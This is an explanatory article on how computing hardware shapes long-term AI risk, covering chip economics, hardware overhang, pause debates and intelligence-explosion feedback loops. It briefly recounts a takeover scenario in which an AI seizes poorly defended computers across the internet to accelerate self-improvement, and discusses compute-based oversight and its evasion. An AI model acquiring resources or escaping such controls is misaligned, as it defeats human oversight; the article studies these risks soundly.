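# How Advances in Computing Hardware Affect Long-Term AI Risk

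## Computing power and three ways it affects AI risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots and coding agents run on specialised chips, and the most ambitious projects use tens or hundreds of thousands at once. The number, price, speed and location of these chips therefore influence how soon more powerful AI arrives, who has it, and what anyone can do to restrain it. People who study long-term AI risk have argued about hardware for more than a decade and still disagree about how much the danger increases when chips become cheaper and faster.

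Compute is the usual name for the computing work done, or available, to train and run AI systems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the word can also mean the number of calculations a processor performs, or the hardware itself. The AI risks considered here include deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and loss of control, which the same assessment defines as AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control".

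### What an AI chip does

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of simple processing units arranged in layers. A very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, sets how strongly the units affect one another. To turn an input into an output, a computer multiplies the input's numbers by the weights and adds up the results, layer after layer. Most of these calculations do not depend on each other, so a chip can do many at once. An AI chip is a processor specialised for this kind of parallel arithmetic. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research group Epoch AI, the leading examples are Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which descend from chips for drawing images.

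A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. An amount of compute is measured in FLOP, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. Confusing the total with the rate is an easy way to misread the literature.

Two training runs with the same FLOP count may have needed quite different amounts of hardware and electricity, because chips work faster on less precise numbers. Epoch AI reports that, as a rough rule, halving the precision of the arithmetic doubles a chip's output. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) warns that, without a fixed reference point, redefining compute can hide an engineering gain.

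Training builds a model from data. The computer repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. Inference uses the finished model, with its weights fixed, to answer a question or carry out a task. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives a rule of thumb for the computation involved in both. Passing one piece of data through the network takes about two FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training also works backwards to find the corrections, which takes about four more, so it needs roughly six FLOP per parameter for every piece of data.

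Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Training takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Writing one token afterwards takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so the model would have to write 30 trillion tokens before inference had used as much compute as training. Popular services do reach such volumes. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) judged that most AI compute goes to inference, although a single training run needs far more than a single answer. The distinction between training and inference has also become less clear, because developers now get a good part of their capability gains during inference, by letting a model work through intermediate steps before it answers.

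### Memory, links and electricity

A chip can only multiply numbers that have reached its processors, so its speed also depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can move data between its memory and its processors. For inference, bandwidth is often the tighter limit. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) divides inference into two phases. In the first, "prefill", the chip processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. In the second, "decode", it produces the answer one token at a time and must read the model's weights from memory again for each token.

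During decode, a chip can spend far more time reading weights than doing arithmetic. As a hypothetical example, if the 100-billion-parameter model stores each weight in one byte, a chip that moves 2,000 gigabytes per second needs a twentieth of a second to read the weights once. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it could finish the arithmetic for that token in a five-thousandth of a second, so its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Operators avoid much of this idle time by answering many users in one batch, so that a single read of the weights serves all of them. But the chip also has to store a running record of each conversation, which takes up more memory as the conversation gets longer.

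The largest models do not fit in one chip's memory, so operators split them across many chips, which must constantly exchange partial results. In training, the main concern has been how much data the links can carry. In decode, the messages are small and frequent, and Ma and Patterson conclude that delay matters more than volume. This is one reason operators pack chips so tightly. A standard Nvidia rack described in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre.

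Electricity supply ultimately limits how much computing power companies can run. One AI chip at full load uses around 1,000 watts, and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, will need about as much power as the city of Seattle. Epoch AI regards power as the main factor in where companies build, well ahead of closeness to users. Distance adds little delay, since a signal takes roughly 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, while a model writing 100 words per second needs ten seconds for a thousand-word answer. People in a country with no advanced chips can therefore use powerful AI, as long as someone elsewhere is willing to provide it.

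### From dollars to capability

Chips fall well short of their advertised peak performance because they spend time waiting for memory, for the network and for each other. The share of peak performance that a workload achieves is called utilisation. Epoch AI puts it at around 30–50% for large training runs, and well-tuned runs often reach 35–50%. Analysts use utilisation to estimate training compute when a company has not published it. For example, OpenAI disclosed that training ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100s. Epoch AI multiplied this by the number of seconds in a day, the V100's peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 0.3 to get 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

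Companies own a mixture of chip designs, so comparing their fleets requires a common unit. The H100-equivalent expresses a fleet's capacity as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply it. In *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), Epoch AI divides each chip's peak rate for 8-bit operations by the H100's rate and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Because the ratio includes only peak arithmetic, two fleets with the same total can differ in memory, in the links between chips and in how much useful work they do.

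Price-performance is the computing performance that one dollar of hardware buys. A new chip may cost twice as much as the old one and still be the better bargain, if it does four times the work. Combined with the size of a budget, price-performance gives the first of two identities:

training compute = spending × compute per dollar

The second brings in software. Better algorithms and data reduce the compute that a developer needs to reach a given capability, which has much the same result as owning more chips:

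effective compute = physical compute × software gain

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, gave an early definition of effective compute. They asked how much more compute a developer would have needed to reach today's results by enlarging older models, with more data and some tuning but "nothing more clever than that". Hardware and software gains multiply because better hardware provides more operations and better software achieves more with each one.

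This example applies the identities to round, invented numbers. A developer rents chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for $2 an hour and achieves 40% utilisation. Each chip-hour yields 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so a dollar buys 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A budget of $100 million pays for 50 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips for about three and a half months, which provides 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. Later, the rent falls to $1 an hour and better methods make each operation five times as effective. The same budget now buys 1.44 × 10²⁶ FLOP of physical compute and 7.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute, ten times the original figure. A newcomer with $10 million can therefore reach the effective compute that once cost the leader $100 million.

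In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects of improved compute efficiency. An "access effect" helps newcomers by lowering the cost of a given level of performance, while a "performance effect" helps leaders by increasing the performance they can get from a given budget. If everyone has equal access to the improvements, capabilities spread, but the biggest spenders stay ahead and are the first to encounter new capabilities, including dangerous ones. Their lead shrinks on tasks where performance has a ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, because further gains hardly matter.

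The second identity needs more caution than the first. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), stress that effective compute is relative to a reference model and a measure of performance, so changing either changes the number. The software gain also depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), attribute 88% of their estimated efficiency gain between 2017 and 2023 (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes that help more in larger training runs. One was the move from an older kind of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and data, known as Chinchilla scaling. If they are right, the newcomer in the example would probably get less than the full factor of five, because it trains at a tenth of the leader's budget.

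An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme version of this point, in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them. If compute is fixed, capability eventually stops rising. The appendix also gives a less restrictive reading of the same evidence, that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were doing large runs, and might find methods suited to small ones under a lasting chip shortage. Past data cannot easily distinguish these explanations. A cap on hardware would slow AI much more under the first than under the second.

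### Speed, accessibility and controllability

One of the three ways computing hardware affects AI risk is by changing how fast AI improves and how fast it acts. More compute allows larger training runs and more experiments, which brings new capabilities sooner. It also lets finished models work faster and in more copies. An agent that works ten times as fast leaves a human supervisor a tenth of the time to step in. A large existing stock of chips could also make AI progress sudden, a problem known as hardware overhang.

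Accessibility concerns who can train or run a powerful system. Far more people can be able to run a system than to train one, since running one copy takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training. The main barrier to running a private copy of a leading model is usually getting its weights. Once a developer publishes the weights, making the model open-weight, nobody can recall it, and users can remove its safeguards and run it without monitoring.

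Controllability is the extent to which anyone can observe, slow or stop the development or use of AI. Hardware offers an unusual way to do this. Sastry and colleagues note that large collections of chips are detectable, sellers can withhold chips from buyers, computing power can be counted, and a few firms dominate key steps in making the chips. Data, algorithms and trained models have none of these properties and are easy to copy. Satellite images can reveal large computing sites by their cooling equipment. Sastry and colleagues want to use these features of hardware to see who is developing what, steer computing power towards beneficial projects and enforce rules. They acknowledge drawbacks, including threats to privacy and a concentration of power in whoever controls the chips. They also accept that specialised models trained with little computing power could be dangerous and escape these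 controls.

One development can move the three factors in different directions. A faster chip that only five companies can afford increases speed but barely improves accessibility. A method for running a strong model on a desktop computer helps university researchers but also makes dangerous uses harder to track.

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described one way more hardware could raise AI risk. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the book, plentiful hardware lets developers build machine intelligence with less understanding, so they will rely more on brute force. A company with enough hardware to train and discard thousands of candidate systems can keep the one that scores best without knowing why it works or when it will fail. Bostrom acknowledged that hardware had brought benefits, including the internet and the research on AI risk that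 spread through it, but thought existing computers were probably good enough for such purposes. Kenzi Amodei objected in the same guide that people in the 1960s could have said the same about their own computers.

More hardware could also lower risk by making more testing and monitoring possible. A developer that wants a second model to check every step an AI agent takes must pay for inference on both, so cheaper inference makes the check easier to justify. Outsiders also need compute, and Sastry and colleagues note that academics have far less of it than companies do, which may lead to less research verifying companies' claims about their systems. Pilz and colleagues add that the owners of the strongest models could use them to find and repair software flaws before others exploit those flaws using weaker models, though in biology the attacker may keep the advantage. These benefits depend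 on someone choosing to use chips for safety when the same chips could train the next model, and competition discourages that choice.

### What different kinds of evidence can contribute

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is now robust empirical evidence of harms from AI-generated media and software vulnerabilities, while the case for risks from future capabilities depends on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Research on hardware has the same split. Theory can show which chains of events are possible and what they would require, but not how likely they are.

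Production and price records are more concrete, though most of the totals are estimates. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI counts Nvidia's chips by dividing the company's reported revenue by estimated prices. For one recent generation, Blackwell, the result was about 15% below the number Nvidia's chief executive had disclosed. An error of that size matters little when estimating how fast the world's stock of chips is growing. But sales figures don't show who is using the chips or for what.

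Tests of new chips measure speed and energy use on particular tasks, often ones that suit the chip's design. Controlled experiments are better at isolating causes because the researcher can change only one thing, such as the speed of the links between chips, but most are much smaller than a leading company's training run. Data from inside AI companies can help show whether chips or researchers are scarcer, but the companies decide what to publish. Released models give direct evidence of what people outside those companies can run.

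The policy record covers the behavior of real governments and smugglers, but we can't compare it with a world without the policies. A working prototype of a monitoring device can establish that the engineering works, but it provides much less evidence that the device would withstand an owner determined to defeat it. Forecasts draw on all of this material and inherit its errors, though anyone can check the older ones against what happened.

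## Theory: how existing hardware could make AI progress sudden

An AI developer with a better model can deploy it by copying a file onto existing chips, whereas a car maker with a better engine still has to build every new car. If enough suitable chips exist when a much more capable model is ready, the world could go from having no such system to having millions of copies within weeks.

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018), a reference page by a group that studies AI forecasting, defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which "enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists" by the time developers produce the software. The argument that an overhang makes progress sudden has four premises:

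1. Chips keep getting cheaper and more numerous, whether or not AI software improves.
2. Developers learn how to build powerful AI only after the world has enough chips to run many copies of it.
3. The owners of those chips can quickly switch them to the new system.
4. Many copies, or very fast ones, accomplish far more than a single copy working at human speed.

If all four are true, powerful AI systems become numerous soon after people first see what they can do. AI Impacts contrasts this with a case in which the software is developed while the hardware to run it is still expensive, so the first powerful AI would be costly and remain rare for a while.

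The third premise can hold even if all chips are already in use. A cloud company that uses its chips to select advertisements can reassign them once a new system earns more per hour, though contracts and existing customers would slow the change.

### Other meanings of the term

People also use "hardware overhang" and "compute overhang" to mean different things, so an argument that is sound for one meaning can fail for another. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a forum post, recommends defining the term at every use or dropping it. If the field must have a single definition, the post's preference is that an overhang exists to the extent that "the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up".

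This is a claim about training, while the AI Impacts definition is about running finished systems. A company that spends $100 million on its largest training run but could afford $10 billion has a large overhang in the training sense, even if running more than a few copies of the resulting model would be too expensive. A rival that has already put every chip it can get into training has no overhang in that sense, but it may have an enormous one in the AI Impacts sense once the run ends and the chips are free.

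Money limits how suddenly anyone could use up a training overhang. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that the second phase of Colossus, an xAI computing site, needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. A thousandfold increase in compute would probably cost at least a thousand times as much, and investors don't know what they would get for it.

*Computing Overhang*, an entry in an online glossary, gives a third definition, in which new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did. This surplus, which comes from inefficient software, can become an overhang in the AI Impacts sense, because an algorithm that needs a hundredth of the compute lets the same chips run a hundred times as many copies of an AI. This could happen after the first powerful AI exists, if that AI helps researchers find the better algorithm.

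### How the idea developed

An early use of the term comes from Yudkowsky's debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how quickly AI might overtake humanity. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined an AI running on a thousand processors and improving itself so slowly that its next changes would take fifty years. The AI then seizes poorly defended computers across the internet, or legally rents a large number. Even if 10,000 times more computing power made it improve only ten times faster, each later improvement would also run on all the new hardware. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile, where more of the same material can start a chain reaction.

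Yudkowsky also described "a subtler sort of hardware overhang". Processors at the time performed about two billion steps per second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times per second, so people owned very fast computers that they did not know how to use for thinking. If they learned how, the speed of thought might jump suddenly. Yudkowsky offered these as qualitative possibilities and doubted that any mathematical model could predict the path.

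Shulman and Sandberg (2010) made the argument more systematic in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*. They started from a popular forecast of the time, that cheap hardware as powerful as a human brain would soon lead to human-level AI. Critics replied that people could have good hardware and still not know how to write the software. Shulman and Sandberg asked what would follow if the critics were right.

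Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of their talk, finds some support for the critics. Computing capacity had grown about a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. AI progress may have depended on rare insights and on experiments that had to be done one after another. In that case, 10,000 researchers working for one year probably could not match 1,000 working for ten.

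They concluded that an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI designs better AI at an accelerating rate, would be relatively gradual if it came early and sharp if it came late. In the early case, hardware is the obstacle. The first human-level AI appears on the largest computer anyone can afford, which leaves little computing power for more copies, and its growth has to wait for new hardware. In the late case, software is the obstacle. Hardware goes on improving long after it is good enough, so the eventual breakthrough can spread across a huge surplus of computing power. Sandberg found it hard to argue coherently for an explosion that was both late and smooth.

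In 2014 the idea reached a wider audience. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) described digital minds copying themselves across cheap hardware until they outnumbered people. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* included hardware in a general formula, which *Superintelligence 6*, another part of the reading-group guide, gives as:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how poorly the system responds to that effort. Recalcitrance may be low for hardware, because a project could grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more chips.

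A comment on *Superintelligence 6* raised an objection that still has force. If hardware is cheap and useful, developers will use it as they work towards human-level AI, so the surplus will probably be gone before they reach it. Another participant suggested that a less capable system might be unable to use the extra hardware, but admitted that something must then explain the sudden change in ability.

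Large neural networks have since weakened both this objection and the reassuring half of Shulman and Sandberg's conclusion, because with these models, progress limited by hardware can still end in an overhang. Developers did use the hardware, as the comment predicted, for enormous training runs. But training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a developer that was short of chips during training has enough to run many copies when training ends. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024) estimates that if methods like those behind today's language models reach human-level performance, the training hardware could run millions of copies at once.

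### How many copies could the training chips run?

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s of useful work, which is 40% of the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s peak in the earlier examples. Together they do 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training in 100 days (8.64 million seconds).

When training is over, the developer uses the same chips for inference. If the model has 100 billion parameters, it needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so:

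tokens per second = 4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) = 2 × 10⁸

If each copy produces 10 tokens (a few words) per second, the chips can run 20 million copies. They can run only 2 million if waiting for memory makes inference ten times less efficient than training.

All these inputs are invented, and the model size is generous. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so a 100-billion-parameter model would have to train on about 576 trillion tokens, or 5,760 per parameter, to use up 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer following the ratio usually associated with Chinchilla scaling, about 20 tokens per parameter, would use the same compute to train a model of roughly 1.7 trillion parameters. Each token would then take 17 times as much compute to produce.

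| Assumption changed | Copies the chips can run |
|---|---|
| None | 20 million |
| Inference ten times less efficient | 2 million |
| Each copy produces 100 tokens per second | 2 million |
| Model of 1.7 trillion parameters | 1.2 million |
| All three changes together | About 12,000 |

Training costs three times as much compute per token as inference, so if the chips are equally efficient at both, the size of the model cancels out:

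number of copies = 3 × training tokens ÷ (seconds of training × tokens per second per copy)

The more data a developer trains a model on in a given period, the more copies of it the same chips can run afterwards. A company that expects many users has a good commercial reason to train a smaller model on more data, because the smaller model is cheaper to serve.

In a 2023 talk at the AI company Anthropic, the researcher Tom Davidson used a similar toy calculation to estimate how much work the copies could do. He assumed the training chips could perform 40 million forward passes per second. A forward pass is one run of the network, which produces one token. Davidson said an early system might need a thousand passes to match one second of a human researcher's work. The chips could then do the work of 40,000 researchers, at a time when leading AI companies had hundreds.

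But 40,000 extra researchers would speed up research by less than 40,000 times, because copies of one model share the same blind spots and some work has to happen in sequence. Yudkowsky, who expected a very fast transition, made the related point that four chimpanzees do not add up to a human, even though a human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's. Copies working on AI research would also need chips for their experiments, which would leave fewer chips for running copies.

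The calculation supports the first three premises of the overhang argument most strongly. It shows that building AI in the ordinary way can create a surplus, without a long wait for a missing insight. It counts only one developer's training chips, so the surplus could be larger, since other owners might add theirs. The fourth premise, that so many copies would transform the pace of events, needs other evidence.

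### Would a pause make later progress more abrupt?

The overhang argument is also an argument against slowing AI development. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* illustrates this with a hypothetical five-year worldwide ban on all progress in AI capabilities. Hardware keeps improving during the ban, so when it ends, developers can immediately train with much more compute than before, and capabilities might leap back to their old trend. Safety researchers would have had less time to study the most advanced models, and society less time to get used to each level of ability. On this view, it would be safer to let AI use as much of the available hardware as it can all along, so that no surplus builds up.

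This version relies mainly on the training sense of overhang, and its strength depends on how the stock of AI chips changes during the pause. For example, suppose the pause lasts five years. Developers would come out of it with 32 times as many chips if the stock available for AI doubled every year, or about 2.5 times as many if it grew by 20% a year. If the pause also covered the production of AI chips, the stock would barely change, or would shrink as old chips failed.

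A pause on AI development might slow chip production even if the law does not mention chips. AI is one of the main markets for GPUs and the only one for Google's TPUs, so a ban on new AI would remove much of the reason to design and build better chips. AI Impacts gives other reasons to doubt that AI would leap ahead after a pause. Governments find it easier to pass regulations than to repeal them, and they often replace a temporary ban with permanent rules. In 1974, the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, and strict guidelines followed when the halt ended. A ban would also drive investors and skilled staff into other fields, and the staff especially would be slow to return.

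To see whether such leaps happen in practice, AI Impacts examined several hundred graphs of technological progress from a database of 135 technologies and 21 case studies. It looked for a clear trend, an interruption with an outside cause, and then rapid growth driven by an input that had kept improving. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, but engines continued to improve. Jet engines were hard for private buyers to get until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car took the record, and speeds rose very quickly for two years.

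Even this case is an imperfect fit, because the record did not quite return to its earlier trend and then stalled again. So few people were spending money on record attempts that one rich enthusiast might have changed the whole graph. Optical cables show a clearer pause and recovery, but the cause was technical, because one generation of the technology needed three design changes at once. The United States fully reversed a ban when it ended Prohibition in 1933, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in the cost of making alcohol.

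AI Impacts concludes that an overhang is plausible and worth worrying about, but that nobody should treat it as the default result of a pause. That seems right, although its search of several hundred graphs is weaker evidence than the number might suggest. Very few of the graphs include a pause that was imposed from outside and later ended completely, so they offer few tests of the theory. A commenter on the forum copy of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* suggested navies between the world wars as an example, because treaties restricted warship building then. Tonnage figures seem to show the pattern for the United States and perhaps for Italy, but not for the other great powers. Tonnage alone cannot establish whether pent-up industrial capacity was the cause.

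Another reply is that a pause could be worth it even if progress is more abrupt afterwards. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from If Anyone Builds It, a website accompanying a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that making AI reliably want what its designers intend takes a long series of research steps, each depending on the last, and that encountering more powerful systems as early as possible does not speed up those steps. If so, a five-year pause followed by a jump may be better than five years of steady progress towards systems that nobody can control.

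The disagreement is mostly about how safety researchers learn. If they learn mainly by testing the newest models, a pause leaves them without new models to study, and the jump afterwards gives them too much to study at once. If they can make progress with existing models and theory, the extra years are valuable even if a jump follows.

If Anyone Builds It also gives reasons to doubt that smooth growth in compute would produce smooth effects. An AI that needed a large share of the world's computing power might find better algorithms and chip designs, and soon afterwards a thousand faster successors could run on the same hardware. There seems to be plenty of room for such efficiency gains, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human uses as much as a large light bulb.

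### Would building more chips smooth the transition?

People who wanted AI to advance quickly have used the overhang argument to support their position. According to If Anyone Builds It, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did so in 2023 and then rushed to build far more computing hardware. The website treats this as proof that the argument was an excuse. Altman's later actions can't show whether the argument is sound, but they do conflict with it. Racing to avoid an overhang makes sense only if chips are scarce enough that AI development uses them up as they arrive, and making chips plentiful removes that condition.

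One argument against sudden progress is that companies now build most advanced chips specifically for AI and use them immediately. Each new batch gives developers somewhat stronger models and a chance to discover what goes wrong, whereas consumer hardware could accumulate for decades before someone found the right algorithm. If moderately capable AI is already widely used to defend networks and do research, the first very powerful system might also have fewer easy opportunities.

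These points give some reason to prefer chips that companies use immediately over the same number of chips available for a new use, but they do not show that a larger stock makes the transition slower. After each training run, the chips can run copies of the trained model, so a larger stock can run more copies. New factories can also switch to making other kinds of processor, and extra supply lowers the price for everyone.

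The date when powerful AI arrives does not by itself determine how sudden the arrival is. If everyone on Earth slept for twenty years and then carried on where they had left off, powerful AI would arrive twenty years later but no more suddenly. Delay makes the arrival more sudden only if chips accumulate faster than the ability to use them. An earlier arrival can also be more sudden. For example, extra chips could bring the first powerful system forward by one year and the stage at which AI transforms the economy forward by three, leaving two fewer years between them.

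Extra chips could still smooth the transition if they made powerful AI arrive so early that its software was inefficient and each copy was very expensive to run. Shulman and Sandberg describe this early, hardware-limited case. But inefficient software also leaves more for AI researchers to improve, and each improvement would free some of those chips. Expanding chip production therefore seems more likely to speed the transition than to smooth it, though nobody has measured either effect.

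### Three feedback loops and the warning they give

This section has so far mostly treated the stock of chips as fixed, with sudden progress coming from a better model. AI could also improve the chips and help make more of them. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops by what AI improves. Each loop has a built-in delay, because a better AI cannot help develop its successor until someone has trained a model, made a batch of chips or built a factory.

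| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Rough chance that the loop alone would sustain acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research on algorithms, data and ways of using models | About three months to train a new model | 50% |
| Chip technology | Research and design at semiconductor companies | Many months to bring new technology into factories and make the chips | 65% |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories, including the physical labour | Years to build a factory | 80% |

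Davidson and colleagues call the percentages very rough, and the estimates leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. The percentages rise down the table because the later loops seem less subject to diminishing returns. For instance, twice as many robots can build twice as many factories, but doubling research may not double the number of useful ideas. Whether the software loop would accelerate by itself depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

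The paper predicts that AI will automate the loops in the order of the table, with the earlier ones still running when the later ones begin. AI companies can observe their own software work and generate data about it. Chip research depends more on physical experiments and on specialised knowledge that people pass on in person. Chip production requires capable robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

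The software loop gives outsiders the least warning, because a company could go through several rounds of improvement inside data centres it already owns, without new buildings or unusual orders. The clearest signs would be internal, so the public would learn of them only if the company shared them. Davidson urged AI companies to look for these signs by tracking the pace of software progress, testing whether models can complete difficult research tasks alone, and measuring how much AI tools help their own staff.

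The three-month delay counts against some older scenarios, such as Bostrom's "fast takeoff" from human-level AI to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days. Davidson and colleagues consider this very unlikely because compute is limited and training new models takes time. But each step could take less than three months. Developers can improve a finished model with further training or better tools, often using less than 1% of the original training compute. They can also shorten the training run and accept a smaller gain. In Davidson's example, a developer whose algorithms have become 10,000 times more efficient could train for one month instead of three and still get a gain of about 3,300-fold.

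Better chips take longer to have an effect because, although a factory may start making a new design within weeks, it needs much more time to produce as many chips as already exist. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this would take about a year, based on how quickly Nvidia's AI chip revenue had been doubling, but note that a developer could collect enough chips for one large training run sooner. Equipment makers, chip factories and their customers would all see parts of the change. Because these companies are spread across Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States, several governments would have some warning and some power to intervene.

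An explosion that required new factories would be the easiest to notice early, because construction sites, power stations and mines are hard to hide and the early stages would take years. Later stages would give less warning. In the "gradual scenario" that Davidson and colleagues describe, growth begins at about the pace of 2020–2024 and eventually becomes extremely fast as AI shortens the delays in building. A country that could build industry quickly, such as China or one of the Gulf states, might also play a larger part than it would in a race limited to software.

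The danger could remain even if AI progress slowed. In another of their scenarios, software improves rapidly until effective compute has risen about a thousandfold, then progress slows because the easy gains are gone. Growth speeds up again later, when better chips and new factories arrive. Governments that assumed the slowdown was permanent would waste the extra time.

The number of chips available at the start affects which of these paths is possible. A software explosion has to run on existing hardware, so a large stock would let developers run more copies of automated researchers, and more experiments, before needing new chips. With a small stock, developers would sooner depend on suppliers and factories, where delays are longer and more people can see what is happening.

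## Production and price records: how fast computing power is growing

How suddenly an AI breakthrough could take effect depends partly on how many chips are already in place. Epoch AI estimates that, by late 2025, the five biggest designers of AI chips had delivered about 20 million of them. Many were older and slower than an H100, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the combined capacity of all the shipped chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

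Most of the growth rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026. The memory bandwidth figure comes from *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), a study of Nvidia's chips since the mid-2000s. "Frontier" models are the most capable of their time. Ranges in parentheses are 90% confidence intervals.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period |
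|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5× (4–6×) | 5.2 months | Since 2020 |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× | About 7 months | Recent years |
| Compute of all AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | Since 2024 |
| Performance per dollar of those chips | 1.49× (1.36–1.66×) | 1.7 years | 2023–2025 |
| Memory bandwidth of an Nvidia data-centre chip | About 1.2× | 3.3–3.4 years | Mid-2000s to 2025 |

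Memory speed has grown much more slowly than arithmetic speed. The same study of Nvidia's chips found that their speed on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years. Over ten years, chips become about 130 times faster at arithmetic but only about eight times faster at moving data to and from memory.

Training compute is also growing faster than chip sales, so the largest training runs take a rising share of the world's chips, though that share started very small. Epoch AI put the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If an H100 can do 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second and utilisation is 40%, 15 million H100-equivalents could do that much work in 12 hours. No developer can use all the world's chips, and most of a developer's own chips are serving customers or running experiments. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. Once these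 developers have taken what they can from other users, chip production would have to accelerate for training compute to keep growing this fast. That is hard when companies already spend close to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure.

### How analysts count chips that companies do not report

Chip companies rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so analysts infer the number, using a different method for each designer. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes the method for Nvidia and AMD, in which analysts divide revenue from AI chips by estimated prices. AMD reports only its total data-centre revenue, which includes ordinary processors, so analysts first have to estimate the AI share. For the second quarter of 2025, they estimated 25–40%.

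Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, whose managers have said that custom AI chips bring in 65–70% of its AI semiconductor revenue. The team uses this share to estimate how much Google spent on TPUs, then estimates the price of one TPU by adding Broadcom's profit margin to the cost of the parts.

The Amazon figure depends on more inferences. Satellite images and Amazon's own statements suggested that two sites built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, had about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips between them. Comments about Amazon's revenue suggested that these were roughly half of all Trainium2 chips, which gives a total of about 2.5 million. For Huawei, the team compared other analysts' estimates for 2025, which range from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). The team chose a figure near the top of that range because SemiAnalysis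 gave much more detail.

Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. This leaves the number of chips very uncertain, but the growth rate less so, because an analyst who undercounts by 30% every year still gets the growth rate right. Errors in the growth rate arise when the size of the undercount or overcount changes, or when the analyst assigns sales to the wrong date. For example, Epoch AI's quarterly table lists 125,000 Trainium2 chips in each of the first three quarters of 2024, although Amazon released the chip late that year, because Epoch AI spread an annual estimate evenly across the quarters. These chips made up about 6% of all the compute in the table for the third quarter, so the mistake barely affects the overall trend.

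The sales figures also count chips on delivery, which may be months before an operator plugs them in, and do not subtract retired chips. They leave out smaller makers, such as Groq and Cerebras, and the chips that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves.

The training series has a different weakness, which is that developers often keep secret the details analysts need to estimate a run's compute. Over five years, growth of 4× a year gives about a 1,000-fold increase, while 6× a year gives nearly 8,000-fold.

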